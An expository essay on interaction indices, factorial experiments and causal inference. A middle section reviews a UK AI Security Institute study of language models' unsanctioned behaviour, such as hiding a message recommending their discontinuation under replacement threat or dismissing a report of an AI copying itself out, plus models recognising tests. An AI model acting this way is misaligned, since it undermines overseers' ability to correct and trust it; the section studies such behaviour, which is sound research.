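Interaction indices extend these scores to pairs and larger combinations. The Shapley interaction index of a combination is its own Möbius term plus a share of the term for every larger combination that contains it. With the guarantor as a third input, the Möbius term for job and debt is still −0.35, and the term for all three is 0.25. The index for job and debt is therefore −0.35 + 0.25/2 = −0.225. This is the average of the interactions without a guarantor (−0.35) and with one (−0.10), so the index does not show that the two differ.

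Other indices divide the larger interactions differently. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs splits the three-input term equally among the three pairs, which gives −0.27 for job and debt. The Banzhaf index multiplies the Fourier coefficient by −2 once for each input in the combination. This also gives −0.225 for job and debt, but with four or more inputs the Banzhaf index generally differs from the Shapley index. A report of the interaction between two inputs should therefore name the index it uses.

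Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX gives the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interaction indices faster. It can then correct them by using sampling to estimate the interactions in the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including some where the explained model was not made of trees.

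The correction removes the trees' bias but adds sampling error. For interactions of k inputs out of n, the variance of that error can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, or for interactions of three or more inputs, it can make the estimates worse.

### Tensor networks

Some newer methods calculate indices exactly with tensor networks, which represent a huge table as a chain or tree of small linked arrays. The Möbius transform is particularly simple in this form because it can be applied to one input at a time. The loan cells, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, are 0.20, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.30. Subtracting the cells without a job from the matching cells with one changes the list to 0.20, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.25. Doing the same for debt gives the four Möbius terms, 0.20, −0.15, 0.60 and −0.35. For n inputs, this takes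 n passes through the table.

Kim and Lee use this to calculate Faith-Shap, an index whose scores best approximate the table using interactions up to a chosen size, with weights based on the number of inputs kept. The index equals the Möbius term plus a correction for larger combinations. The correction depends on how many inputs the combinations have, not on which ones, so the chain of arrays needs only two running counts. The method needs every cell of the table, so it works only for up to about 25 inputs.

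Heidari and colleagues avoid filling the table by fitting a tensor network to the model's outputs. For tables of eight to ten inputs, they used about 250 runs of the model, then reused the fitted network to explain 100 similar cases. On data about diabetes patients, they compared the network's scores with the model's true scores, using a measure on which 1 means the same pattern. The match reached 0.994 for single inputs, but only 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for sets of three. A sampling method with 1,000 runs did no better on pairs and only slightly better on sets of three (0.175), so these interactions are hard to estimate with either method.

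### What can go wrong

Interactions may not be sparse, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when they aren't. Some independent evidence supports the sparsity assumption. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) examined 20 inputs for each combination of language model and dataset, and found that a few interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. Users of SPEX can check each explanation by measuring R² on new masks. The R² of 0.55 for long passages indicates that the listed interactions leave out much of what the model does.

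However, random masks can miss a rule that matters for the original input. Suppose half of a model's output depends on whether one particular word is present, and the other half on whether ten other words all are. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words, so a simplified model that left out the ten-word rule would still have an R² of about 0.996. But the unmasked text contains all ten words, so the rule accounts for half of the output there.

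Another objection is that the masked inputs are artificial. Almost all random masks of a 1,000-word text remove between 450 and 550 words. The R² therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on texts with about half the words missing, which may differ from its behaviour on normal writing. As with interventional filling, one can reply that the results are still facts about the model. Interventional filling can also replace the placeholder, as Kim and Lee do with 100 background records, but each cell then takes 100 runs and can still include unrealistic cases. Masking sentences instead of words keeps each remaining sentence intact but cannot show interactions within a sentence.

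The results also apply to only one input at a time, so an interaction between "never" and "fails" in one review does not show how the model treats these words elsewhere. To learn about a model more generally, one can mask parts of the model instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues switched off subsets of 96 attention heads in a language model, components that pass information between words, and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. The resulting table describes a whole task. Using 5,000 subsets, they identified unnecessary heads more successfully than with a linear model.

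This does not always require estimating interactions, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads most important for solving maths problems. A method that did not estimate interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, because Butler and colleagues had given it ten times as many runs.

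A list of 200 coefficients may be no easier to read than a table. A Fourier coefficient describes whether an even or odd number of inputs is present, which is not how people usually think about words. Converting it to Möbius terms makes each number easier to interpret, but a single coefficient for five words can become 32 terms. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are hard to interpret. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, agree, although Yu helped to develop both methods. They note that the main comparison with human judgement used sentences that people had marked as relevant to a question, and that these annotations did not indicate how the sentences should combine.

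Even a short list of interactions can leave the reader unsure why a model gave its answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version of the puzzle too well. That is plausible, but the coefficient shows only that the four words had a joint effect.

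A program can still use a list that is too long for a person to read. Butler and colleagues used theirs to calculate which words, if removed from a text, would change the model's output the most. On all four datasets, removing these words changed the output more than removing the words that a linear model ranked highest.

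## A twelve-factor test of language models

SPEX and its successors work with inputs that are either kept or masked, and with models that return a score. A table is harder to estimate if its factors have many values, each run gives only a yes or a no, and "yes" is rare. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced all three problems in *Propensity Inference*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They wanted to know what leads language models to take actions that people would not approve of.

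They call such actions unsanctioned behaviour. They tested 23 language models in 11 test environments, each a made-up workplace where the model has an opportunity to take one such action. In one environment, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends discontinuing it. In another, it reviews security alerts and can dismiss a report that an AI system tried to copy itself out of the company's network. Another language model then read each transcript and judged whether the action had occurred.

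### Twelve factors and seven million combinations

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of each situation. They called six of them strategic, because these should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, and the other six non-strategic.

| Factor | What varies | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the instructions give the model a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario have a different goal | 2 |
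| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat | 3 |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review the model's actions | 2 |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would work | 2 |
| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | 8 |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | How firmly the instructions rule out unwanted actions | 5 |
| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 |
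| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | 2 |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Reasoning tag | The label that marks the model's reasoning | 8 |

Multiplying the number of values for each factor gives 7,372,800 combinations for each model and environment. A few environments lacked some factors, such as the spam-filter environment, which had no goal conflict or threat and so had 1,228,800 combinations. The full table for all models and environments would have about 1.07 billion cells. The researchers made 628,653 runs, or about one for every 1,700 cells.

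The researchers drew the values at random but favoured those they expected to produce unsanctioned behaviour. For example, 75% of runs had a goal conflict and 50% had a threat of replacement. Where all 12 factors varied, even the most likely combination had about a 1 in 28,000 chance of occurring in a given run. Models averaged about 2,500 runs in each environment, so most cells in a table of all the combinations stayed empty.

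### An additive model in place of the table

Instead of estimating the cells, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression without interactions:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂).

Here b is a starting level for the model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that the current value of factor i adds. A factor with two values needs one coefficient for the difference between them, and a factor with eight values needs seven. The twelve factors together need 41 coefficients, plus the starting level. Allowing every pair of factors to interact would add 734 more.

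Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. Suppose a model takes the unsanctioned action 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a threat multiplies them by 2, the two together multiply them by 3, which gives a probability of 13.6%.

Random assignment makes the coefficients fairly easy to estimate. Each factor was set independently of the others, so runs with and without a goal conflict have the same mix of threats, dates and instructions on average. Every run therefore helps to estimate every factor's effect. With 2,500 runs and a rate of about 20%, the estimated difference a goal conflict makes to that rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

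Conjoint experiments, a survey method from political science, rely on the same principle. Respondents choose between profiles, such as candidates for office, with randomly assigned attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the usual result, the average marginal component effect, as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and the others keep their joint distribution. This is the difference between two cells of a table with interventional filling. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a similar design to test AI shopping agents, randomly varying the positions, labels, prices and ratings of eight products.

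A regression without interactions can still estimate average effects correctly when factors interact. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), adding interaction terms to a linear model leaves the estimates of the separate effects unchanged if every combination has the same number of cases. This does not hold exactly for the 12-factor study, which used a logistic model and uneven sampling. If its factors interact, each coefficient is roughly an average over the situations the researchers chose to sample, three quarters of which had a goal conflict.

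Järviniemi and colleagues report odds ratios because they consider a rise from 1% to 5% much more important than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That is accurate for rare behaviour, such as a rise from 2% to 3%, but the same odds ratio raises a rate of 50% only to 60%. The rates in the study ranged from zero, for many models and environments, to 7,107 of 7,118 runs for Llama 3.3 70B in one environment.

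### Which factors mattered

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest effects. UK AISI puts the odds ratios for the two goal factors at roughly 1.5, depending on the models' capability. Telling a model to consult people, or not to do anything they would disapprove of, reduced unsanctioned behaviour.

Efficacy had little effect, although a model acting to bring about a particular result should respond to whether its action would achieve it. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' behaviour. They add that the models may have missed the hints about efficacy, which were subtler than the several paragraphs often spent on conflicts and threats.

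They also fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairs of a model and an environment. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. This suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of one model or scenario. However, the percentage excludes pairs without a significant effect, so it does not mean that goals mattered in 92% of all pairs.

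To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit. The improvement depends on which group is added first, so they averaged over both orders, as Shapley values do. For example, suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 alone, the non-strategic ones by 50 alone, and both together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 if they are added first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they are added second. The average is 55, so their share of the total is 55%.

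For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half and was mostly between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI concedes that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since a different choice of factors might have changed it.

### What the additive model leaves out

UK AISI also writes that strategic and non-strategic factors each explained roughly half of all changes in behaviour. But these figures are shares of what the regression explains, which may be far less than all changes.

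Running a combination once doesn't show how much is left to explain, because an unexpected outcome may be due to chance. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore took some of the combinations they had already run, for a few models and environments, and ran each one 29 more times. With thirty runs, the estimated probability for a combination has a standard error of at most 0.09. The researchers could use these estimates to work out how well someone who knew the probability for every combination would predict the outcomes, and compare the regression's predictions with that.

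Even a fuller additive model, which included extra factors specific to each environment, explained only about half of this explainable variation on average. The standard 12-factor model often explained much less. These figures are rough, and one was above 100%. Interactions among the factors could account for much of the rest, but not necessarily all of it. In one environment, a random choice of documents also affected the outcome, and neither regression included it.

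The researchers tested only three of the 66 pairs of factors for interactions. They checked whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or with particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. These were sensible pairs to check, since efficacy should affect a goal-driven model's behavior most when it has a goal.

Järviniemi and colleagues give three reasons for stopping there: interactions have wider uncertainty, many would average out across models and environments, and they are probably smaller than the separate effects. The first is certainly true here. Only about 6% of runs combined oversight with no goal conflict, so the interaction of those two factors would have more than twice the standard error of the effect of goal conflict. But interactions could be hard to find for the first two reasons and still be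 important. If effects cancel across environments, the pooled regression may also be wrong for each environment.

One large difference between environments appeared in "GPU Procurement", where a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often failed to send the email when there was a goal conflict, but almost never otherwise. In many of these failures, the model asked the user for confirmation first, which may be a reasonable response to a tense situation.

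The researchers considered this environment and three others ambiguous. In the second, a model that passes evidence of corporate spying to someone claiming to be from the US Department of Justice might mean well. In the third, a spam filter may flag a theatrical security alert as spam by mistake. In the fourth, models had to check transcripts for cheating, and many did not read every one.

Without these four environments, most effects stayed about the same, but the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Goal conflict varied in only two of the four, so the decline in its effect must come mainly from those two, and the researchers attribute it mostly to GPU Procurement. This decline also weakens their most consistent trend, that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. The additive model gives each environment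 its own starting level but assumes that a factor has the same effect in all of them, so its coefficients could not show that these effects depend on the environment.

### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically did nothing unsanctioned. The researchers modified the environments until the models did, which took around a dozen attempts in some cases. This risks *circular analysis*, in which researchers use the same behaviour to design a test and to draw conclusions from the test.

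Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not it is under threat. A researcher writes ten versions of a scenario with a threat, runs each 20 times, and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. That version will more likely than not show a rate of at least 15%. If the researcher then reruns it without the threat, the rate will probably fall to around 5%, and the threat will seem to have tripled the rate.

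Repeating the runs with the threat would expose this error, but could miss a subtler one. The chosen wording might really provoke misbehaviour, but only in combination with the other details present during the search. Changing any of those details, including the threat, could then reduce misbehaviour without showing that the model was trying to preserve itself.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so a wording that works only with a threat gets less support from runs without one. But their sampling still favoured threats and conflicts, which gave them more feedback about those situations and, they acknowledge, could bias the estimates. The estimates also don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only environments that provoked misbehaviour.

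### Awareness of being tested

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for this suspicion in the written reasoning of models whose reasoning they could consistently access. Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or was certain that it was being tested in 30% of the transcripts they checked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 46%. In one environment, the figure for Haiku was 96%. The few apparent cases among models from other developers were false alarms or ambiguous.

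A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect the results in either direction. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to escalate a security alert but recognised the test and refused to take part. The judge counted the refusal as unsanctioned behaviour because the model had not escalated the alert. Other models might behave better than usual because they suspect a test. The researchers did not have enough data to estimate the overall effect on behaviour.

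More realistic tests may reduce the problem. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own research code. They found little awareness of being tested, and most of it came from prompts that encouraged the model to act as an agent rather than from the environment.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe their method as "behaviourist in nature" because it relates situations to actions without modelling what a language model believes or wants. UK AISI notes that if a goal conflict makes a model delete more messages, the model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may have made the opportunity to do so more noticeable. More runs of the same kind may not settle such questions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that one cannot infer from behaviour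 alone whether an AI system regards its decisions as fair or harmful.

### Smaller studies that report interactions

With fewer factors, researchers can fill the whole table. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested 14 language models in 1,272 conversations. They varied whether the treatment was standard or alternative, whether the user spoke of it positively or negatively, and whether the questions came in one conversation or separately. These are the shares of conversations with unsafe answers:

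| Treatment | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard | 8.7% | 13.4% |

Positive wording raised the unsafe share by about 14 percentage points for alternative treatments and lowered it by about 5 for standard ones, an interaction of about 19 points. The decrease for standard treatments was not quite significant on its own, but the interaction was more than five standard errors from zero, assuming the conversations are independent.

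Kouzy and colleagues present this as the effect of a single factor, whether the user's wording goes against the medical evidence. The unsafe share was 14.4% when it did and 5.1% when it did not. The 9.3-point difference is exactly half the interaction. An additive model of treatment and wording would have shown an average effect of only about 5 points for positive wording and missed the study's main finding.

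On the log-odds scale, there was no significant interaction between this factor and the format of the conversation. Wording that went against the evidence multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 3 with separate questions and by about 4 within one conversation. But it added 13 percentage points to the probability with separate questions and only 6 within one conversation, so which format seems more sensitive to wording depends on the scale.

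Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five older OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. They ran all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt. When asked as an expert, with moderate urgency, to answer in JSON, a common data format, it solved 73.2%, although the separate effects of the three instructions predicted 85.4%.

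For this model, the results for all eight combinations of three constraints fell 3.0 to 12.2 percentage points below the additive prediction. These shortfalls are not independent evidence, because each prediction adds the results for three single constraints and subtracts the same plain-prompt result twice. If that result were two points too low by chance, all eight predictions would be four points too high. Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, although it also includes the interactions between pairs. They found no such pattern in GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini.

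The table also shows why testing one change at a time can mislead. For GPT-4o-mini, asking for JSON raised the success rate from 73.8% to 79.3% when there were no other constraints, but lowered it from 78.1% to 75.4% when averaged over all personas and levels of urgency.

Many tests of AI agents still mostly change one thing at a time. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, in eight variants. When the honest way to finish a task was blocked, the models took the shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often. No variant combined a blocked path with monitoring, so the study can't show whether monitoring would have reduced that increase.

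Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 17 AI shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They found that Llama 4 Maverick was 30.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper of two. The difference was 93.2 points when the products had equal ratings. A strong interaction between price and rating may explain the increase, but the researchers also selected new pairs of products for the equal-ratings test, so other differences between the products may have contributed.

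A middle option between a full table and an additive model is to run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses 16 of the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no choices in training small language models. These 16 are enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten pair interactions, but each pair's estimate also includes the interaction among the other three choices, so it is reliable only if that three-way interaction is small. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) estimates all 28 pair interactions among eight design choices from 167 configurations, and one stands out clearly. If the 12-factor study had used only two values for each factor, a regression with every pair interaction would have needed 66 extra coefficients instead of 734.

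## What a table shows about causes and about the model's workings

Someone who asks why a model gave an output may be asking any of four questions. A table of outcome probabilities is enough to answer only some of them.

| Question | Loan example | What a table can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing this input change the model's output? | Would the probability rise if the form said the applicant had a job? | The answer, if the table comes from running the model with that entry changed |
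| Does the real factor change the real outcome? | Do guarantors make borrowers more likely to repay? | The answer, if the table comes from a randomized experiment, or from records that include whatever affects both factor and outcome |
| Why did this case come out as it did? | Did this applicant get the loan because of the guarantor? | The answer, if chance plays no part and the table has every combination; otherwise usually a range |
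| What steps lead from the inputs to the output? | Does the model check debt before it checks the job? | Only that some steps are impossible |

For an applicant with high debt and no guarantor, changing the job entry raises the loan model's probability of approval from 0.05 to 0.30. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the new entry must have caused the increase. The result holds until the bank changes the model.

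However, it concerns only an entry on a form. To learn about real jobs, debts and repayment, people usually turn to records.

### Confounding

The exercise log that El Gebaly and colleagues used to introduce explanation tables is a small example of what can go wrong. They write that eating bananas or oatmeal beforehand "led to" success 75% of the time. The athlete ate each of these before four sessions, one of them on a Saturday, and the results depended heavily on the day:

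| | Banana or oatmeal | Other meals |
|---|---|---|
| Saturdays | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Other days | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| All sessions | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The 75% success rate for bananas or oatmeal averages Saturday sessions, which always failed, with sessions on other days, which always succeeded, so it doesn't describe the chance of success in any one session. The comparison with other meals is also unfair, because half of the sessions with other meals were on Saturdays, compared with only a quarter of those with bananas or oatmeal. The day is a possible *confounder*, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. If both groups had the same share of Saturdays as the whole log, their success rates would be 64% and 21%, and the difference would shrink from 58 to 43 percentage points.

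The remaining 43 points may not be an effect of the food either. The athlete might eat oatmeal when well rested or before easier sessions, and the log has no column for either. The difference could also be due to chance. If meals made no difference, there would still be a one in twelve chance that both failures on other days fell among the three sessions with other meals. Choosing the meal at random before each of many sessions would deal with all these problems, because nothing else could then influence the choice.

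Some database methods use the language of intervention for something much weaker. In Roy's research, one kind of explanation for a figure is a group of records whose removal would change it. For example, the number of papers from industrial laboratories at SIGMOD, a database conference, peaked around 2000. The top explanations were a few prominent laboratories, because removing their papers would partly flatten the peak. This is exactly true of the database, but if those laboratories had never existed, their researchers might have published just as many papers at other companies. Similarly, deleting the Saturdays from the exercise log raises the success rate from 50% to 78%, but moving those sessions to Sundays might not help someone who is tired by the end of the week.

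### Simpson's paradox

Confounding can also make the worse option look better. USC Dornsife's *Simpsons paradox 1* (2023) reports the results of a study of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), which removes the stones through a small puncture in the back.

| Stones | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
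| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than PCNL for both small and large stones, but less often overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of open-surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of PCNL patients. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* points out that success depended more on stone size (88% for small stones, 72% for large) than on treatment (83% for PCNL, 78% for open surgery), which is why stone size could reverse the comparison.

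*Causal Confirmation Measures* corrects for stone size by giving both treatments the same mix of patients, 51% with small stones and 49% with large ones. The success rates become 83% for open surgery and 78% for PCNL, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures. Neither the original difference nor the adjusted one is statistically significant, so the data illustrate the paradox better than they support choosing open surgery.

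Splitting the data by stone size is right because stone size was fixed before treatment and influenced which treatment patients received, but a reader can't tell this from the numbers alone. Pearl (2013) makes this point with blood pressure in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*. Suppose the table had the same numbers, but its first two rows were for patients with normal and high blood pressure after treatment, and the treatment affected blood pressure. PCNL would then help partly by lowering blood pressure, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide that benefit. If nothing else had influenced the choice of treatment, the bottom row would give the right answer, and PCNL would be better.

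Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Any path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment can carry an association that isn't an effect of the treatment. The rule is to split the data by variables that block all such paths, and not by anything the treatment affects. Stone size lies on such a path because it influenced both the choice of treatment and its success, but blood pressure after treatment does not.

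Splitting a table by a variable can create a false effect even when the variable came before the treatment. Suppose people attend a clinic, before choosing a treatment, either because they are anxious or because they carry a certain gene. Anxious people tend to choose surgery, and the gene slows recovery. Anxiety and the gene are unrelated overall, but attendees who aren't anxious must have the gene. Among attendees, surgery would therefore seem to speed recovery even if it had no effect.

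The loan population has the same ambiguity, because the applicant counts fit two causal explanations. High debt is much more common among people without jobs. If some people had lost their jobs and gone into debt because of an illness, finding a job would not by itself remove the debt. It would then raise the probability of approval by 0.44 on average, the interventional effect. But if jobs accounted for all the differences in debts and guarantors between people with and without jobs, finding a job would eventually raise that probability by 0.58, the observational effect.

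Splitting a table further doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the truth. Pearl describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the groups are also divided by parents' income. Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. It also gives a real case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people known to be infected died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

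The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratios in its subgroups even when there is no confounding. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.8 in one half of the population and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the other. It multiplies the odds by 4 in both halves. In the whole population, the chance rises from 0.35 to 0.65, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. The difference in probability is 0.30 in each half and in the whole population, but someone who saw the odds ratio change after splitting the data might look for a confounder that doesn't exist.

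### Why a single case came out as it did

An average effect may not explain any particular decision. Suppose again that the bank approves everyone whose probability is at least 0.50. An applicant with a job, low debt and a guarantor would still get the loan without the guarantor, or with high debt, but not with both changes. The approval is *overdetermined* because an applicant with a job needs only low debt or a guarantor, and this one has both. Anyone who changed one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the debt nor the guarantor mattered.

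Denials can also be overdetermined. For example, an applicant with no job, high debt and no guarantor needs at least two improvements to be approved. The full table shows which pairs of improvements are enough because it includes the cells where two inputs change.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, filled in complete tables of this kind for groups of 12 neurons inside language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar", the villain, to "Simba", the hero, and Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires.

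Yavuz's study used two-step questions, such as one that required identifying Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the question about Scar, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

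In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two non-overlapping sets of neurons, each enough by itself to overturn the model's original answer. Someone who undid the replacements in one set might see no change and wrongly conclude that those neurons had no influence. Such alternatives were more common when the model's original answer was less certain (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The pattern is plausible because the neurons' effects roughly add up, and a less certain answer takes a smaller total effect to overturn, so more sets of neurons are strong enough.

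### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

When chance plays a part, even a full table usually gives only a range for the probability that an input made the difference in a single case. Suppose the bank approves people at random, with the probability that the loan model gives them. Out of 100 applicants with low debt and no guarantor, it would approve 80 if they all had jobs and 20 if none did. If one of these applicants had a job and got the loan, the table doesn't give the exact probability that the bank would have turned them down without the job.

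The 20 people who would get a loan without a job might all be among the 80 who would get one with a job. In that case, 60 of the 80 needed the job, so the probability that an approved applicant with a job needed it is 0.75. But the 20 might instead be the people the bank would turn down if they had jobs. Then all 80 needed the job, and the probability is 1. The table is the same in both cases, because nobody can apply both with and without a job in the same circumstances.

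Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the *probability of necessity*: the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the factor, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the factor would have produced the outcome in a case that had neither. Let a be the outcome probability with the factor and b the probability without it. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity lies between

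max(0, a − b)/a and min(a, 1 − b)/a.

For sufficiency, one divides by 1 − b instead of a. These ranges are as narrow as the two probabilities allow.

| Factor | Other entries | a | b | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Low debt, no guarantor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75–1 | 0.75–1 |
| Job | High debt, no guarantor | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.83–1 | 0.26–0.32 |
| Guarantor | Job, low debt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.50–1 |

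For people with high debt and no guarantor, a job is nearly always necessary for approval but rarely sufficient. A guarantor is rarely necessary for people with a job and low debt, because most of them would get the loan without one.

If the factor never prevents the outcome, the lower end of each range is the exact value. The lower limit for necessity is 1 − b/a, which is above 0.5 whenever the factor more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubled risk as grounds for legal responsibility. They consider this a conservative reading of "more probable than not" if there is no confounding.

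Combining an experiment with ordinary records can greatly narrow the range. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. The manufacturer could argue that the drug probably wasn't responsible, since only 2 of the 16 deaths exceed the usual rate. But among people who chose for themselves, half of whom took the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

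The trial implies that 14 of every 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. In the records, half the population are non-users and 28 per 1,000 of them died, which is 14 deaths per 1,000 people overall. Non-users therefore account for all the deaths expected without the drug, so every user who died would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to get this result, and real data would rarely be so decisive.

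Adding factors can also narrow the ranges, as *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes for covariates measured before a treatment. In the loan population, the job entry is decisive for applicants who would get the loan with it but not without it. A table of interventional averages for the job alone puts their share of all applicants between 0.44 and 0.64. Calculating the limits separately for each combination of debt and guarantor, and then averaging them, lowers the upper limit to 0.575.

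One can often learn more about a computer program by reading its code than by looking at its table of outcome probabilities. Suppose the bank's program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant with low debt and no guarantor. One version approves people with jobs if the number is below 0.80 and people without jobs if it is below 0.20. Another version also uses 0.80 for people with jobs, but approves people without jobs if the number is above 0.80. Both versions produce the same table. In the first, a quarter of the job-holders who got loans would have got them without a job, while in the second, none would.

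### Many mechanisms for one table

Two programs can have the same table even when neither involves chance. *Gears vs Behavior* compares two closed gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five. Turning the crank moves the wheel in the same way on both, so no amount of data about the crank and the wheel can show which box has five gears.

A similar example in logic is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One method calculates it as "A or B, but not both". Another checks for "A without B" and "B without A" separately, and gives 1 if either is true. The intermediate steps differ, but both methods produce the same four-row table.

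Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether looking inside a network settles such questions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, then searched it in two ways.

First, they removed parts of the network in every possible combination to find *circuits*, smaller networks that still calculate XOR by themselves. They found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each remaining neuron as a simple logical operation and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

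Their other approach started from a formula and looked for neurons that might compute its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas they tried passed perfectly, with 159 ways in total to place them in the network.

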